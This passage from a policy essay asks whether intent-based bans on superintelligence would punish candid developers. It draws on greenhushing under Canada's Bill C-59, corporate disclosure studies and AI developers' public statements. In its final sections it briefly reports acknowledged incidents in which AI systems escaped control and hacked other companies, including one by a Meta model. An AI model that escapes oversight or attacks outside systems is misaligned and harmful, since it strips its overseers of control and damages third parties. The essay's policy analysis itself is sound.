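| Cox | Employees' complaints about notices | Same, since Cox won anyway |
| Rose Acre | Hostile remarks about competitors | Same, since Rose Acre won anyway |
| Google (search case) | Few openly hostile messages | Same, since its contracts were the main evidence |
| McFadden | Recorded calls about the drugs | More convictions overturned |
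| Acty | Advertising and catalogs | Probably the same, given what the shop sold |
| Mitchell | Call to attack a white boy | Guilty of assault, but with a shorter sentence |

Defendants' statements mattered most when the law required a purpose and the conduct had an innocent explanation. StreamCast's software was lawful in itself, and a beating doesn't reveal why the attacker chose that victim. Early work on superintelligence would often be ambiguous in the same way. Statements mattered little in Google's case, because its contracts and market position were visible to everyone, and in Rose Acre's, because the court thought hostility to competitors proved nothing.

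Much of the useful evidence would have survived even if the defendants had thoroughly purged their own files. StreamCast had pitched itself to advertisers, and an informant had recorded McFadden. Investors, cloud providers and former employees hold similar evidence about an AI developer. A developer that scrubs its records can best hide its private reasons for a decision that outsiders can see but interpret in more than one way. If executives choose a research program in a meeting without notes, an investigator may be able to establish what they chose and how much it cost without learning why.

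The table also omits the cases that matter most to the critics' argument, those that prosecutors never brought because the company had written nothing down. Suppose 100 companies break a law that depends on purpose, and half of them have put that purpose in writing. Prosecutors charge 30 of those 50. Of the 50 that wrote nothing, they charge only the five with the strongest circumstantial evidence. They win 80% of the cases in each group, which is 24 cases against companies that wrote their purpose down and four against companies that didn't.

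Of the outspoken companies, 48% were convicted, compared with 8% of the quiet ones, so the expected penalty for candor was 40% of the sentence. The difference came entirely from the decision about whom to charge. Once charged, quiet defendants lost as often as outspoken ones, so someone who read only the reported cases could miss the penalty.

Reported cases can also make a stated purpose look more decisive than it was. Judges like to quote a damning email even when they would have reached the same verdict without it. To measure the penalty for candor properly, a researcher would also need to see the investigations that prosecutors abandoned, and prosecutors seldom publish those files.

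## Studies of companies whose statements became a legal risk

Court records leave out companies that avoided court by keeping quiet. Studies that follow many companies before and after their statements became risky give a better idea of how many did so. Most of these studies concern greenhushing, when companies keep quiet about environmental goals or results, often to avoid legal action or public criticism.

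A company that deletes a statement may have withdrawn something false, which leaves the public better informed. It may also have withheld something true, or changed its plans so that the statement no longer applies. Counting deleted web pages doesn't distinguish these cases. Critics of intent-based bans need evidence that companies withheld true information while carrying on as before.

### An oil sands group empties its website

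In June 2024 Canada's Parliament passed Bill C-59, which amended the Competition Act. A business could no longer publicly claim to be protecting the environment or fighting climate change without "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The burden of proof was on the company, not the regulator. As Sood explains in *Bill C-59* (2025), a briefing note from the Institute for Sustainable Finance at Queen's University, penalties could reach C$10 million for a first violation or three times the benefit from the deception. If nobody could calculate that benefit, the limit was 3% of worldwide revenue.

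The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's six largest oil sands producers, had spent millions of dollars publicizing its commitment to reach net-zero emissions from production by 2050. On June 20, 2024, the day the bill became law, the group's website contained only a notice blaming the amendments, according to CTV News' *Pathways Alliance oilsands group removes all website, social media content*. The Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers cut back its site the same day.

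In a joint statement, Pathways Alliance's *Competition Act amendments silence Canadian businesses taking climate action* (2024), the companies' leaders said the removal of what they had published was a direct consequence of the legislation, unrelated to their commitments or their belief that their claims were accurate. Leah Temper, who works for an association of environmentally minded doctors, replied that the law only required companies to tell the truth and have evidence for it, and called the group's reaction "very telling".

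Environmental groups had already complained to the Competition Bureau, the regulator, that the producers' advertising was misleading. The producers had not made a final decision to invest in their proposed C$16.5 billion carbon capture and storage network. In September 2026 Kendall Dilling, who had signed the joint statement as president of the producers' group, confirmed that the project would be smaller than first advertised. Dilling called it slightly smaller, but Noakes (2026), in *Pathways Proponent Claims Carbon Capture Project Only 'Slightly Smaller'*, put the reduction at half. The producers may have believed in the larger project when they advertised it, but people who relied on the advertisements would have expected a bigger project than the one now planned.

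Companies went quiet long before anyone tried to punish them. Sood found that the Bureau had intervened over environmental claims only twice since 2015, over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Keurig's claims that its coffee pods were recyclable. From June 2025 private parties could also take cases to the Competition Tribunal, but Davies' *Governance Insights 2026* reported that nobody had yet filed one over greenwashing. National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing* describes an engineer's August 2025 complaint against a hydrogen developer as the first such case in the works, so the two may differ on what counts as filing. In the payoff model, even a small chance of a large fine will silence a company that gains little from publicity.

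### How many Canadian companies went quiet

By Sood's count, at least 34 large Canadian companies, or 15% of the S&P/TSX Composite Index, had removed environmental disclosures or added disclaimers because of the law as of September 2024. Most were in energy. The count combines two very different responses, since a company that adds a disclaimer to a report still publishes the report.

Canadian Natural Resources, an oil sands producer, told investors that it could not provide a climate update because of the amendments. Other large companies subject to the same law kept reporting. DeSmog's *Canada’s Oil Patch Blames Anti-Greenwashing Law for Delayed Sustainability Reports* (2024) pointed out that Canadian National Railway published its sustainability report that July.

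Sood also analyzed 204 responses to a public consultation on the amendments. Of these, 173 warned of unintended consequences, chiefly that companies would disclose less or invest less in sustainability. Businesses that want a law weakened have a reason to predict such things, and some of the responses looked as if their authors had used the same template. But the warning was not confined to oil companies. When Sood gave every sector equal weight, the share making it was 88%. (Sood's institute receives funding from Canada's largest banks, which had their own objections to the law.)

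Conor Chell, a lawyer at the consultancy KPMG, told National Magazine that the "vast majority" of companies had removed or significantly revised their disclosures. His clients include many energy and resource companies, which may explain why his estimate is so much higher than Sood's. Three organizations have since surveyed the whole index: the sustainability adviser Millani, in *Perception vs. Reality* (2025); the law firm Torys, in *Climate disclosure at a crossroads* (2025); and Sood's institute, whose results appear in Sustainability Online's *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting around fewer frameworks, says ISF* (2026).

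| Source | Companies | What it counted | Previous survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millani | 211 | Published a sustainability report | 73% | 76% |
| Torys | 217 | Published a sustainability, climate or similar report | 95% | 91% |
| Torys | 217 | Had a public net-zero target | 45% | 39% |
| Torys | 217 | Disclosed emissions from operations and purchased energy | About the same | 86% |
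| Sustainability Online | 212 | Disclosed emissions from operations and purchased energy | 79% | 81% |

Millani and Torys disagree about whether reporting rose or fell, probably because they counted different documents, but neither found a general retreat from reporting. The losses were concentrated among mining and fossil fuel companies. Millani identified 11 that had no report and that blamed C-59 for its absence. Seven of the 11 had reported within the previous two years. If those seven had published again, the share of companies with reports would have been 79% instead of 76%.

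A few companies that don't report can matter a good deal if they are large. Sood's institute found that 79% of index companies reported emissions from their own operations in 2023, up from 72% in 2021. But the share weighted by market value fell from 91% to 88% because several energy producers had removed their disclosures, according to Barchart's *More companies are reporting emissions even as actual reductions lag*. Energy producers are among the companies whose emissions outsiders most need to know.

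The remaining reports may contain less than they used to. Torys found a fall in net-zero targets, which amounts to about 13 companies, and Millani noticed a more cautious tone, with some companies removing emissions targets or the results of climate scenarios. But Millani didn't directly assess the quality of reports, and some of its measures improved. The share of reporting companies that tested their plans against climate scenarios rose from 59% to 65%, and the share that disclosed spending or financing tied to decarbonization or climate resilience rose from 16% to 31%. These percentages cover only the 160 companies that published a report, so a company that stops reporting entirely doesn't count against them.

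### What the public lost

Some of the missing material was probably unreliable. The Times Colonist (2025) reported that KPMG found one or two potential misrepresentations per page in companies' sustainability disclosures, nearly a third of them overly broad language. KPMG sells advice on this subject, and a potential misrepresentation may turn out to be accurate. Still, if even a fraction of these statements were misleading, readers gained something when companies deleted them. Julien Beaulieu, a lawyer who studies corporate climate responsibility, told National Magazine that companies would say less but be more precise.

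Companies seem to have withheld some sound information as well. Millani's chief executive, Milla Craig, said that even firms with detailed environmental plans had become less likely to disclose them for fear of legal scrutiny (McIntyre, *Political and market chaos leave Canadian firms divided on ESG*, 2025). Cenovus, another oil sands producer, withdrew its climate disclosures and said C-59 was the reason. A complaint accused the company of misleading investors by neither affirming nor retracting its net-zero target (Canada Climate Law Initiative, 2025). Investors could no longer tell whether Cenovus still had the target, realistic or not. A developer that stopped discussing superintelligence would likewise leave the public unsure whether it still aimed to build it.

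There is little evidence that the companies' environmental work changed. Lisa DeMarco, a climate lawyer, saw no "huge change in what companies are actually doing", and Chell thought the work had accelerated in many ways. Both know the companies well, but neither offered measurements, and their clients benefit from appearing committed to this work.

A single withdrawal is hard to interpret because the company's announcement can fit several explanations, as the Royal Bank of Canada's did. In April 2025 the bank dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance and said the Competition Act limited what it could report. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called this explanation "a cover" and suspected the bank was disappointed with its returns or wary of provoking President Trump. Beaulieu thought the bank might be doing the same work without advertising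 it.

Even the overall fall in targets may be partly due to causes outside Canada. A greenwashing researcher whose work informed the bill pointed out in Corporate Knights that Amazon, Walmart and FedEx had also weakened their climate promises. All three are American companies whose main market is outside C-59's reach. To isolate the law's effect, a study would have to compare Canadian companies with similar foreign ones.

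### After the government narrowed the law

In November 2025 the Canadian government announced that it would soften the rules, citing "investment uncertainty", according to the law firm MLT Aikins. The change became law on March 26, 2026. According to another firm, Gowling WLG, companies no longer have to follow an internationally recognized methodology when they make claims about their business as a whole, and private parties can no longer take them to the Tribunal for failing to substantiate such claims. But companies still need adequate and proper substantiation, and the regulator can still seek penalties. Private parties can still ask to challenge product claims, and any environmental claim they think is false or misleading.

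Gowling WLG expected less greenhushing as a result, while KPMG's *Changes to Canada's anti-greenwashing laws* (2026) warned that companies still faced legal risk and even more uncertainty. It is too early to say which prediction is right. The survey of 212 companies that Sustainability Online reported in November 2026 does not settle the question, because the increase it found, from 79% to 81%, probably happened before the law narrowed. Its starting figure matches the institute's figure for 2023. The survey also found that companies were referring to fewer reporting frameworks, which could mean that they had settled on a common standard or that they were reporting less.

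Dilling's remarks in September 2026 show that the oil sands producers were again discussing their carbon capture project in public, but not that they had restored what they deleted. Chell said in 2025 that some companies were already disclosing again, in "a scrubbed or sanitized manner". If that continues under the milder law, it would support the theoretical prediction that openness returns slowly once an industry has gone quiet. Companies publish most of their sustainability reports between April and June, so the 2026 reports would be the first to show an effect.

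### When the claim is the offense

Canada's Bill C-59 made the claim itself the offense, whereas an intent-based ban would use a developer's claim to prove a different offense. This difference limits what we can learn about superintelligence from the Canadian case.

A Canadian company could stop breaking the law by deleting an unsupported claim, and it could avoid punishment for new claims by making none. A developer that goes quiet under an intent-based ban but keeps pursuing superintelligence is still violating the ban, and prosecutors may still prove this from its research records. Silence therefore protects developers less than it protected Canadian companies, so developers may be less likely to choose it than the Canadian case suggests.

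But a Canadian company could also keep making a claim safely by collecting evidence for it. Suppose an unsupported claim brought a 10% chance of a C$100 million fine. The company could avoid that C$10 million expected fine by saying nothing, or by spending C$2 million on proper evidence and continuing to make the claim. A developer that is trying to build superintelligence would have no equivalent option under an intent-based ban, because better evidence of its aim would help the prosecution. Since C-59 mainly discouraged claims that companies could not support, and an intent-based ban would mainly discourage accurate ones, the statements developers deleted would probably be true more often than those deleted in Canada.

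Silence would also harm a developer more than an oil company, which can produce oil without a web page about net zero. But the developer's executives might face prison, which no Canadian executive risked under C-59.

### Greenhushing outside Canada

The most widely quoted evidence on greenhushing comes from South Pole, a Swiss consultancy that also develops carbon offsets. It surveyed 1,400 companies in 12 countries, all with relatively advanced climate programs. According to Grist, about 70% were hiding their climate goals, while three-quarters were spending more than before to cut emissions. If the answers are accurate, many companies withheld true information about their climate work without doing less of it.

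The results also suggest that companies with good records can be the most cautious. Among environmental services companies, 88% said they were communicating less about their climate targets, even though 93% said they were on track to meet them. In oil and gas, 72% were keeping quiet. Well over half of the companies that admitted to greenhushing gave changing regulations as a reason. France, which has strict rules against greenwashing, had the highest rate of greenhushing at 82%, and the United States, which had few such rules, had the second lowest. This comparison can't establish that the rules caused the silence, since French and American companies also have different customers and investors.

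The NewClimate Institute, a research group that favors stricter rules on corporate climate claims, doubts that the trend exists. It objects that greenhushing has no agreed definition and that nobody checked what the companies told South Pole. Sustainability managers might like to believe that their company does more than it gets credit for. NewClimate also puts the share of companies going quiet at about a quarter rather than 70%. This matches South Pole's earlier survey, from 2022, in which nearly 25% of some 1,200 companies said they would not publicize their targets beyond the minimum, so NewClimate may have combined the results of two surveys.

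NewClimate has read the climate strategies of more than 70 large companies since 2022 and found no sign that they were retreating from clear, well-supported statements. Instead, companies such as Nestlé, Nike and Volvo Group had dropped doubtful claims of carbon neutrality that relied on offsets. Danone stopped calling individual brands such as Evian carbon neutral, but it also made a more useful promise to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030.

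The studies' different methods help reconcile the two findings. NewClimate studied famous companies that publish long strategies, and it could not detect unpublished plans. South Pole asked companies about unpublished plans but had to trust their answers. Published documents are a good source for learning which claims companies withdrew, but measuring what they withheld requires some independent record of their conduct.

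*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* attempts this for 1,512 large listed companies around the world from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company's internal work from 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it chooses suppliers by environmental criteria, and its disclosure and public commitments from another 24, such as whether it has reported its efforts to cut greenhouse gases. It then tests whether companies that do more also say more.

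The paper begins with a model in which publicity attracts scrutiny, and scrutiny sometimes embarrasses even a well-run company. Suppose well-run companies pass scrutiny 80% of the time and badly run ones 40% of the time. If investors think a well-run company has a 40% chance of being well run, scrutiny will raise their estimate to 49% on average. If they start at 90%, it will rise only to 91%. Publicity costs money, so a company that investors already trust has little reason to seek more of it. As internal work increases, disclosure should therefore first rise and then fall.

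The data partly support this. When the paper sorts companies into ten bands by internal work and adjusts for each company's disclosure the year before, disclosure peaks in the sixth band. Without that adjustment, disclosure keeps rising across all ten bands, though more slowly near the top. The estimated turning point also depends heavily on the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 0.80 in the simpler calculations, 0.72 after adjusting for fixed differences between companies, and 0.45 after also adjusting for past disclosure. The median company scores 0.42, so greenhushing could affect nearly half of companies or only a few exceptional ones.

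Companies with no recent controversies reached the turning point earlier, by 0.05 to 0.13, which fits the idea that companies with good reputations have more to lose. But the direct link between reputation and disclosure was no longer statistically significant once the paper allowed for fixed differences between companies. The study measures exposure to criticism rather than to prosecution, and its data end before many of the newer laws on green claims. It recommends clearer guidance and stricter reporting mandates to help companies report under emerging international standards, but doesn't test whether either would work.

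If the model holds for AI, even a small legal risk may stop a company already famous for pursuing superintelligence from stating that aim, because it would gain little from another announcement. The public would also lose less from its silence than from an unknown company's.

### American companies and the language of diversity

The US government's action against corporate diversity programs resembles an intent-based ban more closely, because companies' statements could help prove a separate offense. Federal law had long prohibited employers from choosing staff by race or sex. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programs that violated antidiscrimination law, and a false certification could lead to a fraud suit. He also told agencies to identify large companies to investigate. A company could still legally say that it valued diversity,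 but its published hiring targets might help an investigator show that managers had unlawfully favored some applicants.

Companies edited their documents within weeks. In March 2025 the New York Times reported that the number of S&P 500 companies using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" in annual filings had fallen by more than half in a year. The president was also attacking these programs in speeches, so a company that depended on federal contracts might have dropped the phrase even without the legal risk.

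Companies with less to fear from American investigators also relabeled their disclosures. In Millani's Canadian survey, 99% of companies with sustainability reports still disclosed something about diversity, and about three-quarters used much the same terms as the year before. But a growing number had renamed these sections, using words such as "belonging" and "equal opportunity". Readers lose little if the figures stay the same, though they may find it harder to compare companies.

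Some companies dropped diversity targets as well as language about diversity. The share of reporting companies in Canada with targets for management fell from 46% to 38%, while the share with targets for their boards rose from 79% to 83%. In the United States, the retailer Target ended its diversity goals in January 2025. Withdrawing a target changes what managers are supposed to aim for, but doesn't show whom they then hire. To find out, a researcher would need workforce data both from companies that changed their language and from similar ones that did not, and companies can stop publishing those data too.

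The old language did not always reflect what companies did. In a 2024 study of American companies, Baker, Larcker and colleagues identified "diversity washers", companies that discussed diversity far more than the makeup of their workforces warranted. These companies received better scores from rating firms but were also more likely to incur penalties for discrimination. When they deleted their statements, the public may have lost very little. The episode is therefore strong evidence that large companies will quickly delete language that could be used against them, but weak evidence about how much true information disappears.

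### What companies disclose when shareholders can sue

In a 2009 paper, the accounting researchers Rogers and Van Buskirk studied American companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, the companies provided less information, cutting back on statements for which shareholders might later hold them accountable, even though Congress had given forecasts extra legal protection in 1995.

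However, many companies that attract lawsuits have just had a bad year, which can make managers reluctant to issue forecasts whether or not anyone sues. Bourveau, Lou and Wang reduced this problem in a 2018 paper by studying changes in state law. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue directors or managers on the company's behalf. Companies covered by the new laws then issued more earnings forecasts and more voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

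One study looks at companies that shareholders had sued, and the other at companies that had become harder to sue through derivative suits. Both suggest that legal risk reduces disclosure. Derivative suits are the better parallel for an intent-based ban because they can concern any misconduct by managers, and a company's disclosures may be only evidence of it. But the increase in disclosure after these suits became harder may have a second cause. It was greater at companies whose shareholders had relied more on lawsuits to discipline managers, so some managers may have disclosed more to make up for shareholders' weaker right to sue.

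In contrast, a 2019 study by Houston, Lin and colleagues found that companies issued more forecasts when the risk of shareholder suits rose and fewer when it fell. The study used three legal changes that raised or lowered this risk. The effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news, which fits Marinovic and Varas's model, in which companies disclose bad news early to avoid being sued for withholding it.

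Legal risk can thus encourage or discourage speech, depending on whether the law also punishes silence. A simple intent-based ban would not punish silence, so it would probably discourage speech, as legal risk did in the first two studies.

These studies mostly count disclosures, so they can't show how much of the missing information was accurate. A company that stops forecasting may have been publishing careless guesses or useful ones. A change in the number of forecasts also doesn't show whether managers ran the company differently.

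### Patents that engineers avoid reading

American patent law penalizes knowledge, much as a charge of recklessness does. A court can award up to three times the ordinary damages against a company that infringes a patent willfully, which requires knowing about the patent. Lawyers have therefore often advised engineers, especially in computing, not to read other companies' patents. The engineers may still infringe them, but opponents will find it harder to show that they did so knowingly.

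Surveys suggest that advice not to read patents has real but limited influence. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor, published surveys of researchers in 2012 and 2017. Some respondents said they had been given this advice, but many read patents anyway, and a good number of those looking for technical information found something useful. The surveys can't show how much duplicated work or accidental infringement the advice caused, because people don't know what they would have learned from patents they never opened.

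When an engineer avoids reading a patent, true information goes unused, although anyone can look it up. The company's conduct may also get worse if it infringes a patent that it would otherwise have designed around. The avoidance doesn't reduce false claims, since the engineer wasn't making any. American courts have responded by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In a 2011 case about encouraging others to infringe, the Supreme Court held that a company could not escape liability if it believed a patent probably existed and deliberately avoided confirming it.

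Under the British draft's recklessness test, an AI developer that declined to check its model for dangerous abilities would usually face more legal risk than a company whose engineers avoid reading patents.

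## What AI developers say about superintelligence and who would be exposed

Under an intent-based ban, prosecutors would begin with what AI developers have already said. Of nine leading developers, five have openly said they are building superintelligence: OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and Alibaba. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek describe their goals in other words. Such bans will punish the most forthcoming companies, as critics expect, only if the companies that say they are building superintelligence also tell the public more about their work than the others do.

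### What each developer says it is building

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. That October OpenAI set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman said that OpenAI might "totally fail" but that being open about the plan was in the public interest.

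OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This is the kind of "objective" that the British draft would prohibit, and OpenAI has set a date for it. But the same post would help a defense lawyer. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up or pause. It also doubted whether it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, and said the decision should depend on human control and democratic choice.

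Meta is less guarded. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was building "personal superintelligence" and would offer free versions to billions of people. He argued that the main danger was a few institutions controlling superintelligence, and that the remedy was to distribute it widely.

Microsoft prefers "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes systems that work within limits, tend to specialize in particular fields and always remain under human control. He gives medical diagnosis as an example. On published case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right 85% of the time, compared with about 20% at best for doctors.

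In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech called "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", which Afra presents in English in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*. Wu described three stages, in which AI learns from humans, then assists them, then surpasses them by improving itself. A year later, he identified recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence, according to 李 (2026), *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Alibaba said in a press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month running its own training experiments and completed 33 cycles of improvement. It said these cycles, along with other training techniques, raised the model's score on a general index of AI ability from 40 to 45.

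Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at its launch that a safe superintelligence was its only goal and only product. To remove public evidence of that goal, it would have to change its name as well as edit its website.

The other four developers' statements are harder to use against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disliked the hype around the term AGI and proposed "powerful AI" instead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic used that phrase in a March 2025 submission to the White House, predicting that such systems could arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Google DeepMind does use the term AGI, and in an April 2025 safety paper its researchers considered it plausible that by 2030 someone would build AI that matched the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. xAI, Elon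 Musk's company, says it wants to understand the universe. DeepSeek described AGI as its ultimate goal in the technical report on its V3 model, but its executives rarely speak in public.

These labels are a poor guide to what the companies intend to build. Amodei's "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and millions of copies could work at once. The American bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems that exceed humans in most domains or tasks, and a court could easily decide that Amodei's system meets it. Suleyman's medical diagnostic system might not, because it is superhuman at only one kind of work. A prosecutor who searched company documents for the word "superintelligence" would find Suleyman's system and could miss Anthropic's main project.

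Some of the talk is also advertising. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes "superintelligence" as a marketing buzzword that technology companies took from a warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Afra's column, noted in its introduction that Alibaba's shares rose after Wu's speech and that the company's leaders had every financial incentive to promote this story. A defense lawyer would say the same of any of these companies. But Alibaba also committed 380 billion yuan over three years to computing infrastructure, which suggests that its talk was more than marketing.

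### Changes of wording since October 2025

A few developers changed their vocabulary around October 2025, when the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out, or September 2026, when legislators announced the American and British bills. Fear of a ban could have led developers to avoid the word "superintelligence" after either event, but these developers had other reasons for the change.

Microsoft announced its superintelligence team 15 days after the *Statement*. It had been silent before then because its deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how large a model it could train (Fortune, 2025). It formed the team once those limits were gone. The word "humanist" may have been meant partly to reassure people who shared the signatories' worries, and Suleyman wrote that Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". Still, a company trying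 to avoid evidence of a forbidden aim would probably not have put "superintelligence" in the name of a new team.

OpenAI's shift from AGI to the "automated AI researcher" looks more suspicious, since it came six days after the *Statement*. Altman explained it as a way to avoid arguments over definitions. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, OpenAI would build the researcher and define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". OpenAI also had a financial reason to be careful with the term "AGI". Under an agreement that it and Microsoft announced the same day, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

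OpenAI also used the more dangerous word, "superintelligence." During the livestream in which Altman announced the dates, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that superintelligence could be less than a decade away, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Under the British draft, a dated plan to automate AI research would be more incriminating than a vague ambition to build AGI.

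The closest example of scrubbing is OpenAI's post of September 6, 2026, which discusses AGI and self-improvement at length but does not use the word "superintelligence". It appeared three days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill and two days before Sobel introduced the British one. This is weak evidence of scrubbing, because the post is about automating research. OpenAI had also analyzed months of internal data for it, so the work had probably begun well before Sanders and Casar's announcement. The post also disclosed much more than a cautious lawyer would have wanted.

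Other companies barely changed their language. Zuckerberg was writing about "personal superintelligence" by July 2025 and used the same phrase 13 months later. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Wu again described the stages leading to superintelligence in November 2025. He returned to the subject in September 2026, after both bills had become public. Anthropic had adopted the term "powerful AI" a year before the *Statement*.

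So far, nobody can show that the proposed bans have affected developers' wording. The critics could still be right, because the threat has been too weak to test their prediction. In the earlier payoff model, the penalty on candor was £600 million for a developer that was certain to face a ban. If the ban had a 1% chance of becoming law, the penalty would be £6 million, less than the value of a little publicity to most of these companies. Developers would also change what employees may write to each other before they changed their public speeches, and outsiders can't see those internal changes. Developers' public wording would be better evidence if one of the bills came close to passing.

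### Who says most about their systems

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures a different kind of openness. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main data sources, the risks it tested for before release, and which outside parties it hired to evaluate them. Only one indicator, whether the company publishes a roadmap of upcoming models and products, comes close to covering a company's stated aims. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, including seven of the nine discussed here.

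| Developer | What it says it is building | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence, through an automated AI researcher | 35 |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | 31 |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | 26 |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Not scored |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Not scored |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | 46 |
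| Google | AGI | 41 |
| DeepSeek | AGI | 32 |
| xAI | AI that helps to understand the universe | 14 |

The three scored companies that name superintelligence have an average score of 31, compared with 33 for the four that don't. There are too few companies for this difference to be meaningful, but the scores don't support the idea that the developers most exposed by their stated aims are also the most forthcoming. IBM, which sells AI to businesses and makes no comparable promise of superintelligence, received the highest score, 95.

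Meta is the clearest case of a developer that talks a lot about superintelligence and discloses little. Its score fell by 29 points in the year that it began to advertise personal superintelligence. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's 2026 essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. The public therefore knows Meta's philosophy of superintelligence in detail but knows much less about how Meta builds and tests its models.

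Anthropic avoids the word "superintelligence", yet Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed almost everything OpenAI did and more. The exceptions were a program that pays people to find flaws in its AI and a policy on keeping and deleting user data. Anthropic's choice of words would give it some protection under a ban that depended only on purpose, but under a recklessness test, prosecutors would have more to quote from its safety reports.

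xAI combines few disclosures with frequent warnings from its founder. Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, reported that xAI shared no information about its training data, the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them. Musk, meanwhile, has compared AI to summoning a demon. Such warnings would help to prove that xAI knew of the danger. But without test results, prosecutors would find it harder to show that a particular model had given the company reason to stop.

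The index is now a year old, and some companies have published more since. Free Systems' *Model Cards* collects 28 model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. It includes nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two from Google DeepMind and one each from xAI and DeepSeek, and most of the collection dates from 2026. Because the cards are a selection, these counts don't show which company publishes most, but they do show that xAI, DeepSeek and Meta have each published some safety information. Safe Superintelligence has had less reason to publish model cards because it planned from the start to sell nothing until its superintelligence was ready.

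Even detailed model cards can be difficult to check. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed some results from ability and risk tests but often left out the methods an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

A developer's exposure also depends on where it works. The British draft covers only activities in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and several American companies have offices. Alibaba has described a program of self-improvement more frankly than almost any other developer, but it trains its models in China and would have little to fear from either bill unless it moved the work. Google DeepMind uses cautious language but could face much more risk, because British inspectors could reach its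 research, managers and records. The most outspoken company would therefore not necessarily be the most exposed. The critics' argument holds best between developers under the same law, where the case would be weaker against a developer that does similar work but has said less, or warned less.

### How legislators have used developers' warnings

Legislators have already used developers' candid statements against them without an intent-based ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quoted promises from three companies. Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay release if its safeguards fell behind. Sanders's office accused the companies of failing to back up these promises and said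 the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". It also cited incidents that all three companies had acknowledged, in which AI systems escaped control and hacked other companies.

xAI, which scored 14 on the transparency index, does not appear in the announcement. This is a small example of what critics predict, since a company that publishes a safety promise gives its opponents a standard to hold it to. But the bill would apply to xAI all the same. Sanders's staff used the promises to argue for a law, not to decide who would be guilty under it.

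Sanders's separate proposal to halt the construction of AI data centers relies even more on executives' words. *Section by Section*, a summary of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, opens with pages of quotations. They include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years and Suleyman's expectation that it would automate most office work within 18 months. The summary also cites a 2023 statement in which Altman asked for coordination to make the development of superintelligence safe, though he did not ask for development to stop. It cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a slowdown or pause if others did the same. A purely American moratorium would not meet that condition, although the bill tries to put pressure on other countries by restricting chip exports.

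The harm from these quotations falls on the whole industry. If Congress halted data center construction, it would stop companies whether or not their executives had ever warned anyone. In the payoff model, this isn't a penalty on candor, because a quiet developer would suffer as much as an outspoken one. A company therefore gains little by silencing only its own chief executive. It would gain more if its competitors stopped talking too, so pressure for silence may come from inside the industry. In his essay, Zuckerberg complains that the discussion among many AI developers is "so filled with doom". An intent-based ban would add a personal reason for silence to this collective one.

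Opponents of a ban also use developers' statements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's roadmap and Alibaba's planned spending of more than $53 billion as evidence that a US-only moratorium would benefit China. If Chinese companies stopped announcing such plans, both sides of the American debate would know less about how serious the competition was.

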